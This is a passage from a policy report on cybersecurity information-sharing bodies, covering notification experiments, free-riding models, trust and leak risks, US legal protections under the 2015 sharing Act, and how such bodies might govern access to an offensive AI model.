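The strongest evidence on whether recipients use shared information comes from experiments with warnings about specific vulnerable machines. Researchers can check over the internet whether the owner fixed the problem, without relying on anyone's account. After Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, was discovered in 2014, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues ran a trial covering about 150,000 vulnerable machines. They warned some operators before others to create a comparison group, and found that warnings raised the rate of patching by nearly 50 percent.

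Heartbleed was front-page news, so those operators may have needed little prompting. In 2016 Durumeric, Frank Li and others tried the same approach with less famous problems, such as industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach. They sent some emails to the contact registered for the network, and others to the national CERT of the network's country or to the American CERT, in the hope that it would pass them on. Detailed emails sent directly to the registered contact worked best. These led to more fixes than sending nothing, but most recipients took no action, and those who acted often fixed only some of their machines. Reminders made no difference.

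This result is discouraging for national CERTs as messengers. Emails from university researchers did better than warnings sent through CERTs, even though the case for using a CERT is that owners will trust it more than strangers. Some CERTs may not have had the right contact either, or may have had more urgent work than going through the researchers' list. The trial tested only the forwarding of bulk warnings. Helping a hospital recover from ransomware is a very different job, and nobody will test it in a controlled trial because that would mean withholding help from half the hospitals.

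These experiments are closer to the defensive use of offensive AI than the studies of threat feeds are. A model like Mythos finds flaws in particular software, and somebody has to repair each one. The trials suggest that if a sector body ran the model for its members and emailed them the results, many members might leave the flaws in place. Members would probably respond better than people who got an unexpected email, because they know and pay their ISAC, but how much better is a guess.

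### Looking for breaches that didn't happen

The closest thing to a test of whether sharing improves security comes from the pandemic. In March 2020 Joshua Saxe, a security specialist at the company Sophos, started the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group that pooled warnings about criminals exploiting the crisis. More than 4,000 people and organizations signed up within three months. The coalition published a free list of malicious web domains that anyone could load into their defenses. Four months after the launch, Sophos AI stated in *Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020) that the coalition's infrastructure "has protected users from cyber-attacks millions of times."

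Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the coalition, told the members that they were researchers, and studied what its list of domains added. They checked whether someone else had already acted against the domains by the time the coalition listed them. If a browser maker was already warning users about a site, for instance, or the registrar had shut the domain down, the listing protected hardly anyone.

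Existing defenses had been faster for 58.4 percent of the domains, but for only 25.1 percent of those connected with COVID-19, so about three quarters of the COVID-19 domains added to existing defenses. However, these domains made up only 1.4 to 3.6 percent of the list. Most of the rest was ordinary phishing and other abuse that companies were already fighting.

The coalition's vetting rules contributed a lot to this. Volunteers first checked submissions by hand, but the organizers later automated the work with VirusTotal, which runs a suspicious item past dozens of security scanners. The coalition listed a domain if ten or more scanners flagged it, dropped it if fewer than four did, and otherwise held it for a person to review. A domain therefore got onto the list most easily when many security companies already knew about it. Only 5.14 percent of the domains that ordinary members submitted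 through the coalition's main channel were listed, and ten people had made 90 percent of those submissions. Members' submissions there supplied 1.23 percent of the list, and security companies supplied most of the rest.

The strict rule did keep the share of legitimate sites on the coalition's list low. The researchers visited 250 newly listed domains within four hours of listing and found that three, about 1 percent, were legitimate websites, though 71 percent of the domains on the list didn't load. They did the same with a pandemic list from DomainTools. It contained more genuine COVID-19 abuse than the coalition's list, 6 percent against 2 percent, but 13 percent of its entries were legitimate sites, including a supplier of welding hardware in Wuhan. Any sharing body has to choose somewhere between these two approaches. If it waits for confirmation, members can safely block what it sends,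 but by then many of them are already protected.

By May 2020 more than 60,000 internet addresses had downloaded the coalition's list. That is evidence that people used it, and the comparison of dates shows that it could have helped some of them. The study doesn't show how many would otherwise have visited one of the new domains and lost something there. Sophos AI's claim that the coalition protected users millions of times could be true if it counts every blocked connection, but many of those connections would have failed anyway.

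In one case from IT-ISAC's ten-year review, a member discovered a working exploit for a flaw that had no patch. It told the vendor and sent IT-ISAC's members the technical traces of the attack, so they could defend themselves two weeks before the vendor released a fix. In another, a company in the food industry's information-sharing center noticed odd activity in electronic bank payments. Several other companies had seen something similar, and an IT-ISAC member investigated and found a fraud campaign across several sectors. IT-ISAC picked these successes to make a point, so they don't show how often sharing fails. But they are believable, and in both the useful step was one skilled person telling others something specific. Studies that count the overlap between feeds would miss this kind of benefit.

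The obvious next study would compare the breaches of members with those of similar organizations that never joined. It would be very hard to interpret:

- The organizations that join tend to be the ones that already have security staff, so members would probably look safer even if membership did nothing.
- Better security staff also notice more break-ins, which could make members look worse.
- An attack that a warning prevented usually leaves nothing behind except a blocked connection in a log, and nobody can say what would have followed it.
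- If IT-ISAC is right that vendors pass shared indicators to thousands of their customers, many non-members benefit too, and the study would underestimate the effect.
- Attackers who find a bank well defended may simply go after one that isn't a member. The members would then have fewer breaches while the sector as a whole had as many as before.

Serious breaches are also fairly rare. Suppose that 5 percent of the organizations in a sector suffer one each year, and that membership reduces this to 4 percent, which would be a very good result. A study would need about 6,700 members and 6,700 comparable non-members, all willing to reveal their breaches, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. E-ISAC has about 1,800 members, and most of the European centers in the NASK survey have fewer than 50, so for most sector bodies a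 direct comparison would be unlikely to detect even a benefit of that size.

### What the weak evidence means for AI access

The studies give good reason to doubt automated feeds of indicators, which cover little, arrive late and often repeat what recipients' defenses already block. They don't show that sharing in general doesn't work, because very little research has measured whether it helps when analysts talk to each other in chat channels and meetings. These conversations are the part of sharing that members tend to value, at least according to the experts ENISA interviewed in Europe.

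Companies keep paying for the sharing bodies, and would presumably stop if they got nothing back. This is some evidence that the bodies are useful to small firms with tight budgets, but it is weaker evidence for large companies. Bouwman and colleagues found that cost hardly mattered to the buyers of threat intelligence they interviewed, who judged its value mostly by informal impressions.

The importance of the weak evidence also depends on what an AI developer wants from a sector body. To confirm that an applicant is a real water utility, an ISAC needs accurate membership records, whether or not its warnings have ever stopped an attack. If the ISAC will run a model and send out the findings, its track record matters a great deal, because the benefit depends on members reading the findings and acting on them.

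AI developers could easily repeat the government's mistake with AIS by relying on measures of activity. The number of organizations that Anthropic added to Project Glasswing in June, about 150, is one such measure, and the number of vulnerabilities a model finds is another. The vulnerability count could rise tenfold because one participant scanned a lot of code, just as one company multiplied the AIS total in 2024.

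Developers can measure the later steps much more easily, though. A developer that hosts its model can see whether an admitted utility has used it, whereas FS-ISAC can't easily tell what a bank did with an alert. The developer can also ask participants how long they took to patch each flaw, and for open-source software it can look this up, because the repairs are public. If there are more suitable applicants than places, the developer could choose by lottery who gets in first and compare how quickly the two groups fix their systems, much as the Heartbleed researchers did by warning some operators before others. A sector body could run a similar test on its members by sending the model's findings to half of them as a written report and following up with the other half by phone.

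## Free riding and the attempts to reduce it

Writing a warning takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to others. Free riding means taking that benefit without contributing. A bank that reads every FS-ISAC alert but never reports the attacks it suffers is free riding.

### Why a firm might spend less on security

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled two firms that share what they learn. Firm 1 spends $x_1$ on security and would lose $L_1$ in a breach. Firm 2 spends $x_2$ and passes on a fraction $\theta_2$ of what its spending achieves, so firm 1 gets help worth $\theta_2 x_2$. Both its own spending and this help reduce firm 1's probability of a breach, $P_1$. Firm 1 chooses $x_1$ to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

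$$P_1(x_1,\ \theta_2 x_2)\,L_1 + x_1$$

Firm 1 keeps spending until its last dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. When firm 2 helps, each dollar firm 1 spends prevents less loss, so firm 1 spends less.

In the simplest case, a dollar of help from another firm protects a firm as much as a dollar of its own spending. If two identical firms would each spend $x^*$ alone, and each passes on a fraction $\theta$ of the benefit to the other, each ends up spending $x^*/(1+\theta)$. For example, if each would have spent $100,000 alone and passes on half the benefit, each spends about $67,000 and gets the equivalent of about $33,000 from the other. Both save money, but they are exactly as hard to break into as before.

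Security improves when the help a firm receives does something that its own spending doesn't. One of the paper's examples uses the breach probability $1/((x+1)(y+1))$, where $x$ is the firm's own spending and $y$ is the help received. With a potential loss of 100, a firm on its own spends 9 and has a 10 percent chance of a breach. With help worth 3, it spends 4 and the chance falls to 5 percent. But Gordon and colleagues found another case in which sharing makes a firm slightly less secure. The firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm still benefits because its total cost falls, but a government that promotes sharing to protect the power grid might not accept the higher risk.

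So far the firms have had to share a fixed fraction. If they can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything. This happens even though, in the model, reports take no time to write and never leak, and a rival's breach brings a firm no new customers. Firm 1 holds back because firm 2, once it has help, will cut its own spending and have less to share in return. Few banks seem likely to hold back reports for this reason. They probably think first of staff time, lawyers and embarrassment, which the model leaves out and which would make sharing even less attractive.

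Gordon and colleagues proposed that the sharing center charge each of two firms for the other's breaches. Suppose a breach would cost firm 2 $1 million, and its chance of one would be 5 percent if both firms shared and spent as they should. Firm 1 then gets a fixed $50,000 a year and pays $1 million whenever firm 2 suffers a breach. Firm 1 breaks even on average if both do what they should, and it has as much reason to prevent firm 2's losses as its own. A real center is unlikely to manage this, because it would need to verify every loss, know how each firm's security responds to spending, and get banks to agree to pay for a rival's mistakes. Gordon and colleagues also mention simpler rewards, such as subsidies for members that share more, but warn that a carelessly designed scheme could encourage breaches.

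### If customers care

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding customers. Two competing firms each decide how much to invest in security, $t$, and how much to share, $s$. They then set their prices. Demand for firm 1's product shifts by

$$B_1 = t_1 - k\,t_2 + d\,t_2 s_2 - g_1$$

Customers like firm 1's own investment, $t_1$, and the term $k\,t_2$ is the business it loses when its rival invests more. The term $d\,t_2 s_2$ is the extra confidence customers have in firm 1 because its rival shares what it knows. The term $g_1$ is the business firm 1 loses when news of its own breaches leaks out, and it grows as firm 1 shares more. Shared information does leak. In January 2003, for example, Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with the American CERT, claiming that CERT had passed on vulnerabilities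 it had reported and that potential competitors had received them.

When firm 1 shares information, customers become more confident in firm 2. Firm 2 can then raise its price, which lets firm 1 raise its own. Because sharing benefits firm 1 by reducing price competition, it is worth more in competitive industries and to larger firms. Sharing and investment also reinforce each other, so when one firm does more of either, the other responds by doing more of both.

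This is the opposite of Gordon and colleagues' result, and the difference depends on whether customers notice the sharing. Security companies' customers plausibly do, since many are large corporations with their own security staff. A bank's customers are much less likely to, since few depositors have heard of FS-ISAC. A water utility whose customers can't leave has no price competition to soften, so in this model it has no reason to share. Many utilities do share, which suggests that the model leaves out some of their motives.

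Free riding also returns if security costs grow with sales, as they do when a company pays an outside provider according to its size. The information a firm shares then lowers its rival's cost on each sale, so the rival can undercut the firm's prices.

Even when customers do respond, firms acting separately share less than would be best for everyone. A center that set members' sharing to maximize their joint profit would get closer to that level, but only if the members didn't also use it to fix prices. These results don't show how much real firms share. *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, Laube and Böhme's survey of this literature, found that many theoretical papers assume sharing is beneficial, often without any empirical check.

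### Twenty firms and one report each

A simpler game includes the cost of writing a report. Suppose 20 firms belong to a center, and each has one attack it could report per round. A report costs the firm that writes it 10 in staff time and legal advice, and gives each of the other 19 firms a benefit of 2. Each report therefore produces a total benefit of 38 and a net gain of 28.

If everyone reports, each firm receives 38, pays 10 to report and ends up with 28. A firm that stays silent while the others report keeps the whole 38. Staying silent saves a firm 10 whatever the others do, so if they play only once, nobody reports and everyone gets nothing.

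Now suppose that they play repeatedly, and that the center expels any silent member for good. Let $\delta$ be how much a firm values the next round compared with the present one, so that $\delta = 0.9$ means the next round counts for 90 percent as much. A firm that always reports gets 28 in every round, worth $28/(1-\delta)$ in total. A firm that stays silent gets 38 once and then nothing. Reporting is worthwhile if

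$$\frac{28}{1-\delta} \ge 38, \quad\text{which means}\quad \delta \ge \frac{10}{38} \approx 0.26$$

If a round is a month, almost any firm meets this condition, since few value next month at only a quarter of this one. An exception might be a company about to leave the industry.

Detecting silence is much harder. If the center catches a silent member with probability $q$ in each round, the condition becomes $\delta \ge 10/(10+28q)$. With $q = 0.1$ a firm must value the next round at 0.78 or more, which is still realistic for most. With $q = 0$ cooperation collapses for any $\delta$ below 1. A center can't easily tell a bank that hid an attack from one that had none, because both send nothing. If it expels everyone who is quiet, it will also expel members who were lucky or well defended.

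Expulsion must also leave a firm worse off to deter free riding, but a former member may still get many of the indicators through a security vendor. If it gets 20 of the 38 that way, the threshold rises from 0.26 to 0.56 even with perfect detection. If it gets 28 or more, the threat of expulsion no longer works, because the firm does at least as well outside as it did as an honest member.

Firms may share more in practice than in the game, because the employees who write their reports may have their own reasons to do so. *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 262 members of an ISAC and found significant associations between members' behavior and how much they shared. Its hypotheses included that members share more when they hope to get useful information back, want a good reputation among peers, and trust that others' information is valuable, and share less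 when sharing takes more time and effort. If reputation matters, FS-ISAC's anonymous reports weaken one motive to share, because unnamed analysts get little credit.

### Who contributes

The data do look like widespread free riding. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (Gillard, Percia David et al., 2022) studied the MISP community run by CIRCL, a computer incident response center in Luxembourg. By February 2022, the community had 1,908 member organizations, which had contributed 39,639 events. Ten of them supplied 67 percent of the events. The most active supplied 19 percent, and the second most active supplied 14 percent with only two user accounts. About three quarters of the organizations had never shared an event with the whole community.

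Some of these may still share privately in smaller groups, which the researchers couldn't see. Counting events also gives a careful analysis the same weight as a quick note. Even so, a handful of people also made most of the members' submissions in the COVID-19 coalition.

People who run sharing centers also complain about free riding. When Popow and Zalewska-Czajczyńska asked ten European ISACs about their main challenges, nine named inactive members, five named difficulty building trust, and four named a lack of money and resources. None named competition between members, although it was a listed answer and members of the same sector are often rivals. This fits the game, in which firms stay silent to avoid the work, better than the idea that they are protecting business secrets. However, the answers came from the centers and not from their members, who might be more frank about competition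 if asked directly.

Older American evidence is more limited. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 *InformationWeek* survey that asked companies whom they notified after a security incident. About 48 percent said nobody, and fewer than 10 percent said an ISAC. Most ISACs were then only a few years old, and many of the companies probably belonged to none.

### Access in return for contributions

The most direct remedy is to make members contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance, which antivirus companies formed in 2014, requires every member to supply threat intelligence daily, according to Sedenberg and Dempsey. Facebook's ThreatExchange also required participation. A daily quota solves the game's detection problem, because a member that sends nothing today has broken the rules whether or not anybody attacked it.

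The quota suits antivirus companies because their products constantly collect new malicious files. A hospital may go months without anything worth reporting, and a daily requirement would either exclude it or encourage it to submit useless reports. Sedenberg and Dempsey thought that these exchanges got better reciprocity partly because they catered to larger, established organizations, which leaves smaller ones to seek help elsewhere. A participation rule doesn't guarantee an active community either. In October 2017, the ThreatExchange home page had not been updated for more than a year.

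Members can also meet a quota without helping anyone. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) compared measuring contributions by volume with using machine learning to score the quality of each indicator. The quality scores identified low-quality contributors that the volume measure had missed, and the paper regards them as free riders in effect.

Scoring quality well is hard, though. If a center rewarded indicators that no other member has, a made-up address would qualify. To prevent this, the center would have to wait until other evidence confirmed the indicator, which would delay the reward. Members who know the formula will also tailor their submissions to it, as companies do with any target that affects what they pay or receive.

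Gal-Or and Ghose's model suggests a cheaper way to reduce free riding, by having one firm commit before the others. In the model, when the first firm to join fixes its level of sharing, the second responds by sharing more, and both earn more than if they had decided at the same time. A center could try this by asking its largest members to publish what they will report. The effect still depends on customers rewarding sharing, so it might fail in a sector where they don't.

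### Smaller circles

Economists have long argued that small groups can more easily provide something that benefits all their members, because each member's absence is more noticeable. Security specialists seem to agree. By 2016, eight of the largest American banks had formed their own sharing group, one of about two dozen subgroups within or associated with FS-ISAC. Sedenberg and Dempsey also describe groups that admit individuals only after existing members nominate them. One interviewee said that as a group grows, people become less sure who is receiving their information and leaks become more likely. Sedenberg and Dempsey concluded that larger groups share less information, and what they share is less sensitive.

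In the game, a smaller group does better only if its members tell each other more. With 8 firms instead of 20, a report that costs 10 and gives each reader a benefit of 2 produces a total benefit of only 14, and the threshold rises from 0.26 to 0.71 even with perfect detection. If the 8 firms trust one another enough to send a full account of an attack, worth 8 to each reader, the total benefit is 56 and the threshold falls to 0.18.

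The Western Cyber Exchange, a regional group that Bakis and Wang describe, had trouble building this kind of trust. It began in 2010 to serve Colorado, Wyoming and New Mexico, with universities, companies and government bodies as members. It was restructured in 2016 because of weak trust, unclear purposes, a very mixed membership and too little money. The Northeast Ohio CyberConsortium, which started in 2015, learned from an earlier group's mistakes and was soon sharing effectively. But it relied almost entirely on its members' unpaid labor, which Bakis and Wang thought would have to change as it took on more work.

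Smaller circles also disadvantage everyone outside them. The largest banks have many analysts and probably see new attacks early. If they discuss an attack among themselves first, a credit union may get a shorter warning later, or none. Sedenberg and Dempsey note that people who belong to both kinds of group can carry general knowledge from one to the other, but this depends on those members remembering to do it.

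### Letting machines report

Another approach is to collect data automatically, so that members don't decide whether to report. The electricity sector does this through the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), a data exchange between utilities, E-ISAC and the Department of Energy. Each participating utility installs a device at the edge of its network that records information about incoming and outgoing traffic and sends it, encrypted, to the department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Analysts there compare it with what the government knows about attackers, including classified intelligence, and the utilities receive warnings.

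Automatic sharing changes a utility's incentives considerably. The utility decides once, when it joins, and sending each additional piece of information then takes almost no effort. It also can't stay silent about an attack by accident or because a lawyer is worried. Analysts can notice the same suspicious address at several utilities even if none of them has realized that anything is wrong.

Joining is still voluntary, so a utility can free ride by staying out and reading whatever E-ISAC sends to all its members. A sensor at the edge of the network also records only the traffic that crosses that edge. It would record traffic between an infected computer and an outside server, but it might miss an intruder who entered through a contractor's laptop inside the plant.

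Commercial security products do something similar on a larger scale. Sedenberg and Dempsey point out that antivirus software and managed security services collect data from their customers and can feed it back into the sharing network. A dentist's office that would never write a report can contribute this way. But customers have no say in how the vendor uses the data or who else gets it.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want governments and AI companies to study whether a system like CRISP could detect attacks by AI agents. They expect the steps of such attacks to span several models and platforms, so that no single company sees enough to recognize the attack. A developer can monitor the use of models it hosts, but not requests to a competitor's model or to an open-weight model on a private machine.

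### Compulsory reporting

Governments can also require organizations by law to report incidents. The EU's NIS 2 directive does this in many sectors, including energy, transport, banking, health and drinking water. Covered organizations must send their national response team or another authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notice. Authorities can fine organizations that don't comply.

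In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. It requires companies to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, but only after CISA issues a final rule specifying who must report what. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. At the end of 2025, no company yet had to report under the law.

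These laws address only part of the free-riding problem. They require companies to report to the government, but other companies benefit only if the government passes the information on quickly. CIRCIA requires CISA to send industry anonymized reports on attack campaigns, but this step can take days or weeks, as it did with the Treasury's warnings. The laws also focus on serious incidents, which leaves out the payroll email that a bank blocked in time, though its details might help another bank the same morning.

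A legal duty to report can also discourage a company from looking for incidents. The deadline starts when the company realizes that something has happened, so a company with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report. Mermoud and colleagues, writing in 2019 about earlier laws, noted that people still seemed reluctant to share and might even "game" the rules. Members' fear of regulators adds to this reluctance. Even perfect enforcement wouldn't solve everything, because in Gordon and colleagues' model, firms that have to share still spend too little on their own security.

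A sector body could write its own compulsory rules, but Popow and Zalewska-Czajczyńska warn that making all sharing mandatory might put people off joining. NIS 2 compels reports to the authorities but also requires governments to allow voluntary exchange among companies.

### Silent readers

A warning isn't used up when a firm reads it, and sending it to one more firm takes almost no effort, so a silent member may not be the problem that all of these remedies assume. If one of the 20 firms in the game never reports, it still gains 38 a round from the other 19 reports, and nobody is worse off because it reads them. Expelling it would eliminate that gain. A government that wants hospitals to be hard to attack could count a hospital that reads and acts on every warning as a success, even if it never writes one.

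On this view, the three quarters of CIRCL's members who share nothing with the whole community may be the people the platform should serve. Gillard and colleagues also found that members finished describing new threats faster as more organizations joined. In their statistical model, a 10 percent increase in the number of organizations was associated with a decrease of about 3 percent in the time members took.

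That second finding is weak support. The community grew steadily, so anything else that improved over the years, such as the software, could produce the same pattern. The data also stop in February 2022, so a finished event from 2012 could have taken up to ten years, but one from 2021 could have taken little more than a year at most. The researchers say they couldn't establish causation.

A more serious problem with the silent-reader argument is that it depends on some members continuing to report. When two thirds of the events come from ten organizations, the community could lose much of its supply if one or two of them stopped contributing, as happened to AIS when a federal partner stopped sharing. Silent members may also know things that active ones don't. If criminals are testing a new technique on small hospitals, and small hospitals never report, nobody else is warned, however many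 members read the reports.

Each additional reader of sensitive information adds a risk of leaks. Sharing access to an offensive AI model has greater drawbacks, because computing power is limited and each extra user could misuse the model. A body that passes on such access therefore has stronger reasons to ask for something in return than a body that passes on warnings.

A body governing access to offensive AI should also ask its members for different information. A bank that finds a flaw in widely used open-source software could repair its own copy and tell nobody, leaving every other user exposed. A developer that hosts the model could make reporting such flaws a condition of access and check its own records to see whether the model had found any. This works much better for flaws in other people's software than for a member's own misuse of the model, which the member has far stronger reasons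 to hide.

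## Trust, legal protection and the separation from regulators

Reporting an attack costs more than staff time, because somebody may use the report against the firm that sent it.

### What a member risks

If the story of the fake payroll notice gets out, the bank whose employee opened it looks careless, and customers may assume that the attackers got further than they did. The embarrassment is much larger if the bank didn't stop the attack early, so banks have the most reason to hide the incidents that other banks could learn the most from.

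The bank's lawyers will probably worry more about lawsuits. If the attackers took customer data, the customers may sue, and their lawyers will want to read everything the bank told other companies. If an analyst wrote in a members' chat channel that the bank had put off a patch since March, that message would help the customers' case. Sharing can also be illegal in itself, because network records may contain pieces of private messages, and American wiretapping and electronic privacy laws restrict who may disclose those. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Congress removed the risk of lawsuits under these laws in 2015.

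Antitrust law is a risk because the members of a sector center are often competitors, and competitors who meet regularly and swap information can look like a cartel. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities issued a policy statement to reassure companies that sharing cyber threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. But the agencies can withdraw the statement, and it doesn't stop private companies from suing. According to IT-ISAC, cautious company lawyers prefer a statute.

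Finally, a regulator may fine the bank for the weakness that its report describes.

It is hard to tell how often any of this happens. IT-ISAC calls the risks "real or perceived," and a perceived risk is enough for lawyers to hold up a report.

### How trust forms and why it thins out

A bank can share information without trusting every reader completely, as long as the expected loss from a leak is smaller than the benefit of sharing. If a leak of the full story would cost the bank $200,000, and the advice it gets back from other members is worth $2,000, sharing is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 1 percent.

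Now suppose that each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the story on, independently of the others. The chance that it leaks from a group of $n$ readers is

$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

If each reader independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a bank's report of an attack, the chance of a leak is just under 1 percent with 10 readers, about 10 percent with 100, and 63 percent with 1,000. With 7,000 readers, roughly FS-ISAC's membership in 2017, a leak is nearly certain. The bank can therefore share the full story with about ten people, but it can send the attackers' server address to everyone, because a leaked address would do the bank almost no harm.

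Repeated contact makes each reader less likely to leak. Analysts who have worked together for years know who is careful, and any of them who leaked would lose the others' help. But these relationships take time to build, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the group. Eight people make 28 pairs, 50 make 1,225, and 7,000 make about 24 million, so in a large center most people who read an analyst's report are strangers to that analyst.

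Large groups also find it harder to identify who leaked information. In a group of eight, the sender has seven suspects and can ask them, but in a group of thousands, the threat of expulsion does little to deter leaks because nobody knows whom to expel.

*In Small We Trust* (La Macchia and colleagues, 2016) found that people regarded small groups as more trustworthy than large ones, and they seem to expect this before they have any experience of a particular group. A sharing body shouldn't set its size by the limit of about 150 stable relationships per person that popular accounts often cite, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar derived from the brain sizes of other primates. *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (Lindenfors and colleagues, 2021) redid the calculation and got confidence intervals that ran from 2 people to 520.

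The evidence from cybersecurity itself is thin. Sedenberg and Dempsey concluded from only 16 interviews that larger groups share less information, and that what they share is less sensitive. Their conclusion is consistent with the small groups that have formed inside the large centers.

Sponsorship lets a group grow without every member knowing every other. Most members of FIRST do not know a new team, but they know its sponsors or somebody who does. This trust weakens at each step. If each person in a chain is right about the next one 95 percent of the time, a chain of three is right about 86 percent of the time. An AI developer would depend on such a chain if it relied on a sector center, which relied on a member firm's contact person, who vouched for an employee.

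With anonymity, the bank needs to trust only the center's staff, not the readers. Murdoch and Leaver (2015) discuss the drawback in *Anonymity vs. Trust in Cyber-Security Collaboration*. Readers judge a warning partly by who sent it, and members who never learn each other's names don't build the relationships that would let them share more later. Anonymity also gives little protection in a small sector, where a description of the victim's equipment may be enough to identify the victim. It is no use for access to an AI model, because somebody has to know who the user is.

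### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress tried to reduce the legal risks with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also set up the government's automated feed of indicators. (The Act has the same initials as the agency CISA.) Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company may share indicators and defensive measures with other companies or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would otherwise forbid it. The rest of the Act adds protections for this sharing.

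| Risk to the bank | What the Act provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss them | The bank must have followed the Act's rules |
| Antitrust claims | Exchanging indicators, or helping a competitor deal with a threat, is not a violation | No cover for price fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts |
| Public disclosure | The government must withhold shared indicators from public records requests, and the bank keeps its legal privilege and trade secrets | Other laws may require disclosure in a criminal prosecution |
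| Regulatory penalties | No government may use shared indicators to regulate or punish a company's lawful activities | Agencies that regulate cybersecurity may draw on them when writing or applying rules |

The Act's requirements for companies are fairly light. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. It must also protect what it receives against unauthorized access and respect any lawful restriction the sender placed on the information. The last requirement gives some legal weight to the color labels of the Traffic Light Protocol, since an American firm that forwards a RED warning probably loses the Act's protection.

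The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) shields the bank from lawsuits over sharing an indicator or monitoring its own systems, but customers can still sue it for losing their data. To be protected when it sends indicators electronically to the federal government, the bank generally has to use the process run by the Department of Homeland Security, with exceptions such as talking to its own regulator about a threat. The law firm K&L Gates warned in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that companies shouldn't assume they are protected when they report flaws to Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, because a university runs part of the reporting route.

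The U.S. Code also allows federal agencies, including law enforcement, to use shared indicators for purposes other than catching hackers, such as responding to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, threats to children, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Privacy was one of the main points of dispute in 2015. Inspectors general have since found no case in which anyone shared personal information in breach of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

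The Act creates no duty to share a warning or to act on one. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, it also gives federal agencies no authority to withhold indicators from a company because the company sends none back. The government therefore cannot exclude free riders from its feed, though a private center can set its own conditions by contract.

The Act's definition of an indicator includes security vulnerabilities and methods of exploiting them, so a center that circulated flaws found by Mythos could probably rely on the Act's protection. The Act fits access to Mythos itself much less well. A model isn't a piece of threat information, and it isn't clearly a defensive measure, because it can also be used for attacks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI.

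### Lapses and extensions

Congress wrote the Act to expire on September 30, 2025, and let it expire. The bill that ended a government shutdown revived it on November 12, with a new end date of January 30, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* It lapsed again briefly before a spending law extended it to September 30, 2026. A stopgap package then moved the date to December 11, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

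On December 8, 2026, three days before the Act was due to expire, the House of Representatives released another stopgap. The *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) replaces December 11 with March 19, 2027. The package would keep the Act in force until then, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). Neither chamber had yet passed it.

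Hardly anyone in the debate over renewing the information-sharing law opposes sharing. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long renewal to include limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of having threatened free speech through its past work on disinformation. The Biden administration denied this, and the Trump administration wants a renewal without conditions. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress on November 1 for a ten-year renewal. The House put a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defense bill, but the Senate left it out. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in 2027, and Maggie Hassan is likely to succeed him, so the next attempt may go better.

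The Congressional Research Service warned that without the Act's explicit permissions, companies might share less and the market for some security services "may collapse". IT-ISAC, which was lobbying for renewal, expected less damage. It wrote that its own sharing began before the Act and would continue, though an unknown number of companies would probably drop out. The sector centers kept working through the six-week lapse in 2025, but this is weak evidence about the effect of losing the Act, because most companies expected Congress to renew it and anything they had shared before the lapse stayed protected.

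Repeated short extensions of the law may do more harm than the gaps between them. A company that joins a center signs a contract, connects its software and gets its lawyers to approve the arrangement for several years. The lawyers can't easily do that when the law behind it may expire in three months. A hospital deciding whether to let a sector center run an AI model on its systems would face the same problem.

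### The White House memo

The White House tried another approach on December 7, 2026, with a memo telling agencies to "immediately review their existing policies" on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting and to encourage voluntary sharing, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Agencies have 12 months and are to propose ways to reduce the liability that a report can bring, according to Stan (2026) in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*. A company that reports a flaw would still have to fix it.

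The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) describes the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress fails to renew the Act. The memo can replace only part of the Act. A president can tell agencies not to punish companies for what they volunteer, which deals with one of the bank's worries, but can't order a court to dismiss a customer's lawsuit or exempt competitors from private antitrust claims. The next administration could also withdraw the memo in a day.

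### Private meetings with the government

The Act protects data. Companies also want to talk to agencies about plans, priorities and weaknesses, and another legal arrangement previously covered those conversations.

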